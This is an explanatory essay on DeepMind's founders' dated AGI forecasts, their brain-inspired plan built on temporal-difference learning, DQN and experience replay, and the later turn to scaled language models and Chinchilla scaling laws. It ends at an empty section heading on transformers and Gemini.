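# DeepMind's brain-inspired plan for AGI and its dates after the turn to language models

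## What did DeepMind's founders predict, and when?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 it merged with Google Brain, another Google research group, to become Google DeepMind. Its most famous systems are AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a Nobel Prize. From the start, the founders' larger aim was to build a machine with general intelligence. They had a rough idea of when that would happen, and Legg put his estimate in writing in December 2009, before the company existed.

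Hassabis was a chess prodigy and then a video game developer before he turned to neuroscience. The Stanford business professor Jennifer Aaker, introducing a conversation with him published by McDowell (2026), recounts that his doctoral research dealt with patients who had damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure that supports memory. They had trouble imagining new scenes as well as recalling old ones. Legg started as a software engineer. According to a 2023 TIME profile, he read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, made a prediction about human-level AI, and took the prediction seriously enough to return to university for a doctorate. He met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Suleyman, an activist and a childhood friend of Hassabis, joined them to start the company. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis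 (2019) announced that Suleyman was leaving and credited him with helping to get DeepMind off the ground and with applying its research in Google's products and in health care.

Legg is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. Hassabis stopped running the laboratory day to day in August 2026 to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) includes his message to staff, in which he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand".

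### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, unlike a program built for one job such as chess. Definitions vary in how much they require. TIME described AGI as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Legg and Hassabis direct with a Google colleague, uses a stricter definition. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A predicted date for AGI means little without a clear definition, and Legg's early forecasts lacked one. In 2009 he wrote of "roughly human level" AGI and proposed no test. Two years later he called "human level" a rather vague term, since any real machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others.

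A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers that link the units. A training procedure runs the network on examples and adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers.

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by scoring the outcomes of its actions, so that it shifts towards actions that led to higher scores. DeepMind's first big result combined this with deep learning to play old Atari video games. Hassabis told the Stanford audience, in the conversation McDowell published, that the work began with Pong, a simple bat-and-ball game. The agent received the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen but was not told where the ball was. For months (six as he remembered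 it, though perhaps only two), it lost every game 21–0. Money was running out, and he wondered whether the company was ten or even twenty years too early. Then the agent won a point, and before long it was winning games.

A language model is also a neural network, but it learns from text. In its basic training, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a large share of what people have put on the internet. Researchers have made these models bigger and given them more data and computing power, a practice called scaling. This has improved the models more than most researchers expected, and led to chatbots such as Google's Gemini.

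### Legg's figures

Legg reviewed his predictions on his blog at the end of each year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. (He also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened.) To be more exact, he now gave a mode of about 2025, an expected value of 2028, and a "90% credibility region" from 2018 to 2036. He based these estimates on the growth of computing power and on what neuroscientists were learning about the brain's methods.

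The mode of a forecast is the most likely year. The median is the year that AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after. The mean, which Legg called the expected value, is the average of the possible years, weighted by their probabilities. The three coincide on a symmetrical curve, but a forecast of this kind is lopsided because AGI could not arrive before the day Legg was writing and could arrive very late. Those late years pull the mean above the mode. Legg explained that the gap came from the probability he gave to the 2030s, which raised the mean, and that he had not grown more pessimistic during the year.

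Carl Shulman objected in the comments that Legg was too confident. He argued that if equally well-informed people disagree widely about the date, anyone who puts 90% on an eighteen-year window needs to explain why the others are wrong. Legg replied that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and AGI, and that the few he had asked gave similar estimates, though he conceded "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as an expert who disagreed strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that he doubted cognitive science would do much to help build AGI. That does not really answer the objection. Legg gave his evidence in the post but did not explain how he got from it to the probabilities, so nobody else could have repeated his reasoning to check the width of the window.

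On 31 December 2011 he announced that he was again leaving his forecast unchanged, and this time he specified it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve simple problems it had not met before. The closest thing DeepMind built was Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It appeared in 2022, more than two years after his deadline, and could not process sound.

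In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If *m* is the median wait and σ measures the spread, the mode is *m*·e^(−σ²) and the mean is *m*·e^(σ²/2). Legg's mode and mean therefore determine the whole curve once a starting date is chosen, but he did not name one. Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16, which gives a σ of about 0.37 and a median wait of about 15 years, or even odds by about 2027. The same curve reaches 10% around 2021 and 90% around 2036, reasonably close to what he had written in 2009.

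Earlier in 2011, however, Legg had given different numbers in an interview on the blogging site LessWrong. The interviewer asked for the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no war or disaster interfered. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

| Date of statement | Mode | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009, blog | about 2025 | none stated | 2028 | 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
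| 2011, LessWrong interview | none stated | 2028 | none stated | 10% by 2018, 90% by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011, blog | 2025 | none stated | 2028 | log-normal, no range stated |

The middle answer fits the blog posts to within a year or so, but the last one does not. The 90% region in the 2009 forecast ends in 2036, which leaves at most 10% for all later years, however the leftover probability is divided. In the interview, Legg left 10% for the years after 2050 alone, so he must have put more than 10% on the years after 2036. A log-normal curve through the three interview years has its mode near 2022 and its mean near 2032, and it gives roughly a one in four chance that 2036 ends without AGI. The supposition about wars and disasters doesn't explain the difference, because it removes causes of delay and so should shorten the late tail. Perhaps Legg was just answering quickly. The difference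 affects how his forecasts are scored, since an AGI that arrives in 2045 would be nine years outside the 2009 range but inside the range from the interview.

In the interview, Legg himself also changed 2028 from a mean into the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance. TIME later quoted the 50% version and reported that Legg had first made the prediction more than two decades earlier and had never changed his mind. In 2009, though, the guess he described as ten years old was 2025. By 2024, the date had also been described as a mode. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Demis Hassabis*, told Hassabis that Legg's "modal outcome" was 2028, then added that this was maybe his median.

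The numerical error is small, since the median of Legg's curve is only a year before 2028. But people who quote 2028 alone leave out that his written forecast gave 2025 as the most likely year. Constantin reports that in September 2026 Legg told the *Financial Times* it was premature to say AGI had been achieved. By his own judgement, then, AGI did not arrive in the year he thought most likely. This does not refute his forecast, because his log-normal curve put more than half of the probability after the end of 2025.

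### The "20-year project"

Hassabis gives a rounder figure of 20 years. He told Patel that when the founders started DeepMind in 2010, they "thought of it as a 20-year project". He said they were on track, which he found rather amazing because such projects usually stay 20 years away. According to Shortform's summary of a February 2024 episode of the podcast *Hard Fork*, he also said that the original 2010 business plan had forecast 20 years to AGI.

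The document itself would settle that claim. Without it, the earliest dated uses of the figure found in a search are these interviews, fourteen years after the event. Older sources show the ambition but give no schedule. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes Hassabis on a stage by San Francisco Bay in August 2010, hesitating before he said aloud that his subject was how to build AGI. In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016), he likened DeepMind to an Apollo program for AI. His 2019 anniversary post does not mention being halfway through a 20-year plan, though it would have been a natural place to do so; he wrote only that there was a long way left to go. The investor pitch he recalled at Stanford had two steps, solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, but no timeline.

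Still, the claim is probably true in substance. The best evidence is the 2009 forecast on Legg's blog, which dates from the months before the company started and points to about the same time. In 2026 Hassabis attributed the number to Legg, saying that Legg predicted 20 years in 2010 and that they were "pretty much on track", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. If so, the two founders' dates are one forecast, and their agreement should not count as extra support for it. The 20-year figure also rounds Legg's forecast a little generously, since 20 years from 2010 is 2030, five years after the date he wrote down as most likely and two years after his mean.

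Suleyman has no known dated forecast from the early years, though he may well have named a year in a talk or interview. The founders' known predictions are therefore Legg's numbers and Hassabis's later recollection of them.

The founders made those predictions when their plan was to take hints from neuroscience, build general learning algorithms, and train them as agents by reinforcement learning, with games as the testing ground. When the LessWrong interviewer asked Legg what milestone would suggest that human-level AI was within five years, he named a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding from one game to another. Most of the progress since then has come instead from models that learn by predicting text. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said that probably the only scientific surprise of the past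 15 years was how well transformers, the network design behind these models, worked for language.

Despite the size of that surprise and the change of route, the predicted dates for AGI appear to have hardly moved. In the same conversation, Hassabis put AGI at about 2030, give or take a year. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) later reported that he expected it within two to three years.

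## What did the founders take from the brain, and how well did it work?

The founders' 2010 plan started from the human brain because the brain proves that general intelligence is possible, and because each discovery about how it works should reduce the number of designs left to try. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) later described the first reason in terms of search. There are enormously many ways to build a machine, probably very few would produce human-level intelligence, and the brain is the only known example of that intelligence.

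Legg gave the second reason in the comments under his December 2009 forecast. People had told him for years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He replied that the brain does it, which is "a good hint" that it can be part of a working design. As such hints accumulate, he wrote, the space that must contain a working design "contracts exponentially". If each hint rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten hints leave about one in a thousand, and twenty leave about one in a million.

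That arithmetic works only if the hints are correct and independent of one another, which is a demanding standard for findings about the brain. A more basic weakness is that the brain is only one design that works. Others may work too, and some may be much easier to build out of computer chips, but a researcher who followed every hint would rule those out. So the argument gives a good reason to expect that a brain-like design would succeed eventually, but not that it would succeed first.

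In 2009 Legg thought that what was known about the brain already suggested "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", with layers of increasingly abstract perception and action, a separate system for precisely timed movement, and reinforcement learning underneath. Leading experts told him that they already had a pretty good idea of how the reinforcement learning part worked. He expected neuroscientists to be of little help with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, for at least five years, and guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute for that part of the design.

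### Algorithms, not cells

Hassabis had reached a similar view in a different way. In the Kurzweil Library's interview *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he said that he had taken a doctorate in neuroscience because it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". Two days later, in August, he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists his talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI".

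Systems neuroscience is the study of the algorithms and structures the brain uses, rather than the details of its cells. Hassabis told the interviewer that he did not care how "wetware" such as synapses and neurochemicals carried out the algorithms. The brain works under constraints that silicon does not share, so even a correct algorithm might need a different implementation. He contrasted his approach with projects that copied the brain's circuitry, such as Blue Brain in Switzerland, and said that AGI was at least 50 years away by that method.

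The 2017 paper states the same preference using a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated a system's goal, the process that achieves it, and the physical machinery that runs the process. Hassabis and colleagues wanted to take the goal and the process from the brain. They treated resemblance to biology as a guide rather than a requirement, since for an engineer "what works is ultimately all that matters".

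In 2010 Hassabis also said that he most wanted to learn from the brain how to get from perception to abstract knowledge, for instance from images to an understanding of what a city is. No good machine-learning method could do this. He and his colleagues at University College London were looking for the brain's method with brain scans and recordings from single cells, and they planned to build whatever they found into an AGI system. The plan relied on discoveries that nobody had yet made, so it was more ambitious than taking hints from textbooks. The abstract of his May 2014 talk, UCL ELLIS's *General Artificial Intelligence* (2014), described DeepMind's approach as combining the best techniques from "deep learning, reinforcement learning and systems neuroscience".

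The anonymous blogger Al Fin thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a reply to Legg's 2009 post, Al Fin argued that human intelligence "is not algorithmic", and that computer scientists misread the cortex, which is complex and often chaotic, when they look for programs in it. On this view, anyone trying to build intelligence out of algorithms has no working example to copy. Inventing something usually takes longer than copying it, so Al Fin expected forecasts such as 2025 to fail.

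Al Fin did not explain what "not algorithmic" means. If it means that no program could do what the brain does, the post offers no evidence for it, and Al Fin allowed that machines might find an algorithmic path of their own. If it means that neurons do not follow anything like a written program, Hassabis could have agreed, because his plan needed only that some of what the brain does can be described as steps that a computer could carry out in its own way.

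Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Hassabis took opposite sides on whether AI should be modelled on the brain in *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*, published in *Nature* in February 2012. Brooks thought the idea was circular. Alan Turing modelled his abstract computer on a person doing sums on paper, neuroscientists then modelled the brain on Turing's computer, and now AI researchers proposed to model their computers on the brain. He doubted that this would produce any deep insight. The biologist Dennis Bray added that one synapse contains hundreds of different proteins, which no single line of code can represent. But his objection applied only to reproducing a brain, and he recommended copper and silicon for building ever more intelligent machines.

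Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who co-founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, made the most useful criticism in that exchange. He agreed that knowing the brain's algorithms would help AI enormously, but he pointed out that signals travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly in the brain than in a processor, and that the brain's layered, parallel structure compensates for this. He argued that the best methods for a computer should exploit its speed and almost unlimited memory, even if the brain works differently. His argument has held up well, since language models learn from far more text than any person could read.

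In his contribution to the exchange, Hassabis said that neuroscience could suggest new algorithms and could also show that an existing algorithm was worth pursuing because the brain turned out to use it. His best example of the second use is temporal-difference learning.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a way to learn predictions of future reward. A simple learner would make a prediction, wait for the final outcome, and then correct itself. A TD learner corrects itself at every step, because it treats its next prediction as a stand-in for the outcome. Let V(s) be the total reward that the learner expects from situation s onwards. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives reward r on the way, it makes this change:

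V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which compares what the learner expected at s with the reward it has now received plus what it now expects. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count less than near ones. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the prediction.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets a drop of juice worth 1. All predictions start at zero, α is 0.5, and γ is 1 to keep the sums simple.

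| Trial | Error when the tone follows the light | New V(light) | Error when the juice follows the tone | New V(tone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.6875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

On the first trial, the juice is a complete surprise and only the tone gains value. On the second, the light also gains value, because the tone now predicts something good. The update for the light doesn't use the juice itself. Over further trials, the error at the juice shrinks towards zero. The light arrives without warning, so it causes an error equal to its current value, which climbs towards 1, and the surprise moves from the juice to the earliest sign of it. If the experimenter withholds the juice from the fully trained monkey, the error when the juice was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

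The light's gain on the second trial resembles second-order conditioning, an effect psychologists had found in animals, in which a signal acquires emotional significance through another signal rather than directly through the reward. According to Hassabis and colleagues, this effect was particularly important when Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed TD methods around 1981.

The link to neuroscience came later, in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the firing of neurons that release the chemical dopamine looks like the error term in TD learning. Schultz had recorded from these neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. They fire in a burst when the monkey gets unexpected juice. After training, they fire at the signal that comes before the juice and no longer at the juice itself. If the juice doesn't come, their firing drops below its normal rate at the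 moment the juice was due. Dayan was Legg's supervisor in London when Legg wrote his 2009 forecast, which helps explain why TD learning is so prominent in it.

This is good evidence because Sutton and Barto had written down the rule for other reasons, and its error signal turned up in cells that had played no part in its design. But it supports a fairly broad claim. In 2009 Legg noted that the data seemed to fit three different versions of reinforcement learning and expected the picture to clear up "in the next year or so". Eight years later, Hassabis and colleagues still claimed only that the brain implements "a form of TD learning". Researchers had learned from the brain that this kind of learning was worth having, but the details that would have narrowed their search further were slow to arrive.

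### Replay and the Atari games

The deep Q-network, or DQN, won DeepMind's first points at Pong. It uses Q-learning, a close relative of the TD rule. Q-learning predicts the value of each available action in each situation. Q(s, a) is the total discounted score expected if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. After every move, the algorithm pushes Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the points just scored plus the discounted value of the best next action. A neural network computes these values. It takes the last four frames of the game, reduced to small grey images, and outputs one value for each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes moves at random, so that it keeps trying new things.

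Researchers had known since the 1990s that Q-learning can become unstable with a neural network. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) explained why in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so the network keeps learning from almost the same example. The agent's behaviour also affects what it sees next. If it starts to favour moving left, most of its new examples will show the left side of the screen, which can reinforce its errors.

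Their main remedy was experience replay. The system stores each step as a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, and keeps the latest million records. To learn, it draws 32 of them at random and updates the network on those. Random draws mix old situations with new ones, which breaks up the runs of similar frames. The system can also learn from the same record many times.

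Something like this seems to happen in the brain. When a rat rests or sleeps after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire again in the same order as during the run, only much faster. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed a reason why a brain would need two learning systems. A network that learns one task and then another tends to overwrite the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In their theory, the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them to the slow-learning cortex, mixed with other experience, so that new lessons do not erase old ones. Hassabis and colleagues therefore called DQN's store "a very primitive hippocampus".

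The 2013 version of DQN played seven games. It beat all earlier learning methods on six and an expert human player on three. On Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, it averaged 168 points against the human's 31. At Pong it won by 20 points on average, while the human lost by 3. But on Q\*bert it scored 1,952 to the human's 18,900, and on Seaquest 1,705 to 28,010. "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning", the paper that introduced DQN, attributes these failures to the games' need for a strategy over long stretches of time. DQN used the same settings for every game except Space Invaders. It normally chose a new action on every fourth frame, but the blinking lasers in Space Invaders were invisible at that interval, so for that game it chose on every third.

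The larger test came in February 2015, when *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, reported results on 49 games in *Nature*. DQN outscored the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them. The researchers also compared it with a professional games tester, on a scale where random play counts as 0% and the tester's score as 100%. DQN scored more than 75% on 29 games, which they treated as broadly human-level. On Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and destroyed them from above.

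The human tester had about two hours of practice at each game, while DQN had about 38 days of playing time, more than 400 times as much. DQN used the same learning algorithm for every game but needed a separate network for each. It therefore met only half of the milestone that Legg had named in 2011, because it learned many games from raw perception but carried nothing over from one to the next.

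DQN's clearest failure was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key to score any points. According to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a set of notes on the paper, DQN scored 0 on that game and 2.5% of the human level on another adventure game, Private Eye. A TD learner can only pass value backwards from a reward it has found, and an agent that explores by pressing random buttons almost never reaches the key. DQN also discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision and made 15 decisions a second, so a point seven seconds away counted for little more than a third of its value. Uber later reported that its Go-Explore algorithm had scored over 35,000 on Montezuma's Revenge, more than three times the previous best. Go-Explore keeps a record of the places it has reached, returns to a promising one, and explores from there.

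### How much credit does neuroscience deserve?

In 2017, after DeepMind had built DQN and AlphaGo, Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick published a paper in the journal *Neuron* on what they believed the study of the brain had contributed to AI. All four had a background in neuroscience. They credited the field with the idea of neural networks, with convolution (a way to process images) and with reinforcement learning. They also traced to it recent work on attention, on several kinds of memory, and on learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. They admitted that other researchers often did not acknowledge this contribution.

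The paper was just as specific about what machines lacked. They did not have an infant's grasp of objects and physical space. They needed far too many examples, whereas a person can recognise a new handwritten character after seeing it once. They could not plan by imagining the future as flexibly as people do, and they transferred little of what they learned to new settings. The paper admitted that nobody knew how people or animals manage high-level transfer either, and that neuroscientists had hardly studied it. The brain still showed that transfer, which Legg had singled out as a milestone, was possible, but it gave few clues about how to achieve it. The paper nevertheless predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable".

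The historical part of their case is uneven, and convolution is its strongest example. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that individual cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to simple features, such as edges, in one small part of the scene. Other cells combine those responses, so the exact position of the feature matters less. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network on this pattern in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues later trained such networks to read handwriting. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detectors across a whole image and pools the results, much like the cells Hubel and Wiesel described. DQN used one to read the screen. But convolutional networks learn by backpropagation, which did not come from biology. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Etter (2025) points out in *The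 brain as a blueprint* that we still don't know how the brain adjusts its own connections.

Reinforcement learning grew out of both the psychology of animal learning, which gave Sutton and Barto their starting point, and engineering. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* describes the same two-way exchange as the *Neuron* paper, in which psychology and neuroscience laid the foundations and the finished theory then changed how scientists understood dopamine. The *Neuron* paper leaves out the engineering side. The target that DQN learns from is a form of the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman devised in the 1950s for problems of optimal control, such as steering a system as efficiently as possible. Much of the credit the *Neuron* paper gives to neuroscience belongs to psychologists who watched animals behave and never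 recorded from a neuron. The paper does say that it uses "neuroscience" in the widest possible sense, to include psychology, which makes its claim easier to defend but also weaker.

Experience replay is older than the main theory said to have inspired it. Hassabis and colleagues wrote that replay was "directly inspired" by theories of how the brain's memory systems interact, and the main theory they cite is the one from 1995. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the technique to Long-Ji Lin in 1992, and DeepMind's 2013 paper cites a report on teaching robots that Lin wrote in 1993.

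DeepMind's descriptions of replay also changed. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues justified it entirely on technical grounds and did not mention the brain. Neither Hassabis nor Kumaran co-wrote that paper. Both co-wrote the 2015 paper, which calls replay "biologically inspired" and cites Lin alongside the work on the hippocampus. In the same week Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, called it "neurobiologically inspired" and put it first among the reasons for DQN's success.

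Hassabis, who had spent years studying the hippocampus, may well have encouraged the team to use Lin's method in conversations that a list of references would not show. If so, the brain was a reason for choosing replay, though not the source of it. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that DQN's performance deteriorated severely without replay. But the 2015 paper reports that performance also suffered without another component, for which nobody at DeepMind claimed a biological model. This was a second copy of the network that stays frozen for a while so that the learning targets do not shift with every update.

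Attention is the hardest case because the word covers several things. Primates concentrate on one region of a scene and then another, which inspired a 2014 DeepMind network that took a series of "glimpses" of an image. The attention in transformers came from machine translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced an early version in 2014 so that a translation program could look back at any part of the original sentence instead of compressing it all into a single summary. In a transformer, every word in a passage gets its own set of weights, which determine how much it draws on each of the words before it. During training, the network computes all of these weights at once. The glimpse network reduced computation by skipping most of its input, whereas a transformer compares nearly everything in its input with everything else.

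Recent papers disagree about how close the resemblance is. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) states that the operation in transformers "emulates" covert attention, the ability to attend to something without looking at it. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the weaker phrase "loosely inspired", which fits the history better, even though a closer resemblance would support its argument for more neuroscience in AI.

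All four cases can be read more sceptically. *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* argues that early models that strictly copied neural processes performed badly, that computer scientists made progress once they turned to engineering and mathematics, and that researchers looked for similarities to the brain only after the systems worked. Replay and transformer attention fit this pattern fairly well. Convolution does not, because Fukushima drew on Hubel and Wiesel before anyone had a system that worked.

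The founders' own interest in the brain probably gave them confidence in a neglected approach. It cannot have given them the ideas themselves, since all of these except attention were in print long before 2010. Few people in 2010 thought that reinforcement learning would lead to general intelligence, and the dopamine evidence was a good reason to think otherwise. Legg also had a theoretical reason, which he had before he began working with neuroscientists. Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, the notice for a seminar he gave as a postdoctoral researcher, records that he had written his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, the originator of AIXI. This is a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, defined by the reward it collects. What Legg learned from neuroscience confirmed the case for reinforcement learning that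 he already had.

### Gato

In May 2022, *A Generalist Agent*, by Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind, described Gato, the last well-known product of the agent programme. DQN had needed a separate network for each game, but Gato used one network, with the same 1.2 billion adjustable numbers, for 604 tasks. On more than 450 of them, it reached at least half the score of an expert, usually another program.

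Gato is a transformer that learned the way language models do. Reed and colleagues converted text, pixels, button presses and the positions of a robot's joints into a single kind of sequence, and trained the network to predict what came next. For the games and simulated robots, most of the sequences were recordings of agents that DeepMind had already trained by reinforcement learning. Gato learned to imitate those agents, but never learned from a reward itself.

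Gato had the kind of generality that the founders had wanted from an agent, but reinforcement learning now served mainly to produce examples for a sequence predictor to copy. Gato was general mainly in that it could do many tasks it had been trained on examples of. It scored modestly on most of them and relied heavily on specialist agents for those examples, so it was weak evidence that skill at one task had made it much better at others.

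### "Inspirational direction"

Hassabis now describes the debt to neuroscience more loosely than he did in 2010. In his 2024 conversation with Patel, he called it "inspirational direction" rather than "a one-to-one mapping" of specific algorithms. He still listed reinforcement learning, experience replay and attention among the clues that neuroscience had provided, and he repeated the argument that the brain proves general intelligence is possible. He said that people push harder once they know a thing can be done, because only the timing is then in doubt.

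This retreat was smaller than it may seem, because Hassabis and colleagues had already written in 2017 that neuroscience had rarely provided complete solutions and had mostly helped by raising questions and supplying first leads. His expectations for the future changed more. At an October 2023 panel published by CBMM (2023), a research centre on brains and machines, Hassabis said that AI had become "very engineering-heavy" and that the systems were moving away from how the brain works. He thought inspiration from neuroscience had perhaps peaked, although he still saw room for ideas about memory. He had come to this view "four or five years ago", in 2018 or 2019, when the benefits of scaling seemed to be holding up. A year or two before that, he and his colleagues had predicted that neuroscience would become increasingly indispensable.

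On the same panel, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, went further. He said the main thing AI took from the brain was the idea that a big network of simple units could do complicated things by changing the strengths of its connections. The idea was so implausible at first, he said, that nobody would have tried it without the brain's example. For 50 years he had also believed that making an AI system a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but he no longer did.

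The panel's chair was Tomaso Poggio, whose model of vision Hassabis had praised in 2010 as the kind of brain-inspired algorithm he wanted to build. Back then Hassabis had hoped that experiments on the brain would reveal how to get from perception to abstract concepts. He told the panel that even five years earlier they would have been debating how machines could form such concepts, and whether the machines would need bodies or simulated worlds to do it. "It just turns out," he said, "there is this other way to do it." The other way was to train very large models on what people had put on the internet. He compared this material to the coal and oil that happened to be in the ground when the Industrial Revolution began.

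## How did scaled language models become the main route, and had the founders foreseen them?

The other way starts with training a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Given "She dropped the glass and it", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. Say the next token in the training text is "smashed". If the network gave that token probability *p*, its penalty, called the loss, is −ln *p*. The loss is about 0.01 for a probability of 99%, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.6 for 1%. Training then uses backpropagation to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers on its connections, so that "smashed" would be slightly more probable next time.

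The next token in the text is the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything, and researchers can use as much text as they can collect. Predicting it well also requires knowledge beyond grammar. A network that has learned what usually happens to dropped glasses will have a lower loss on this sentence than one that has not, so training favours internal mechanisms that capture such facts. To write, the model picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the passage, and repeats.

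### What a scaling law says

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's average loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased its size, its training text or the computing power used to train it. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%, provided that text and computing power were not in short supply. A laboratory could therefore train small models, draw the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

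Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra computing power on size. With ten times the computation, they would have made the network about five and a half times bigger and used less than twice as much text. DeepMind researchers showed two years later that this was a mistake. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

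L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. No model can get below the constant 1.69, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. Each shrinks as the network or dataset grows, but more and more slowly.

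DeepMind already had a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
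| Predicted loss, with the floor of 1.69 (rounded) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited size added little to its loss, while its shortage of training text added five times as much. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss by 0.03, but its additional training text lowered it by 0.09. Gopher's loss of 1.99 means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.3 equally likely tokens, and Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 reduced that to about 6.9. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%.

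The formula gives the best balance between N and D for a fixed computing budget. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the budget fixes the product of N and D. Under that limit, the loss is lowest when N grows as the 0.45 power of the budget and D as the 0.55 power, so size and data should increase nearly in step. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the paper's graphs and found that the formula, with its published constants, fitted them poorly. Their own constants reduce Chinchilla's predicted advantage from 0.06 to about 0.03.

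Scaling laws forecast a model's training loss, but Hassabis told Patel in 2024 that loss sometimes fails to track the abilities people care about. He said a laboratory can often predict the loss of a big model without being able to predict its score in mathematics or on MMLU. He added that forecasts stretched over several orders of magnitude sometimes fail, and that the training recipe needs adjusting at each new size. He therefore thought laboratories should scale up by at most about tenfold between one generation of models and the next. So even in 2024, scaling laws could not show how much scaling would be enough for AGI, or whether any amount would be.

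### From the transformer to Gemini

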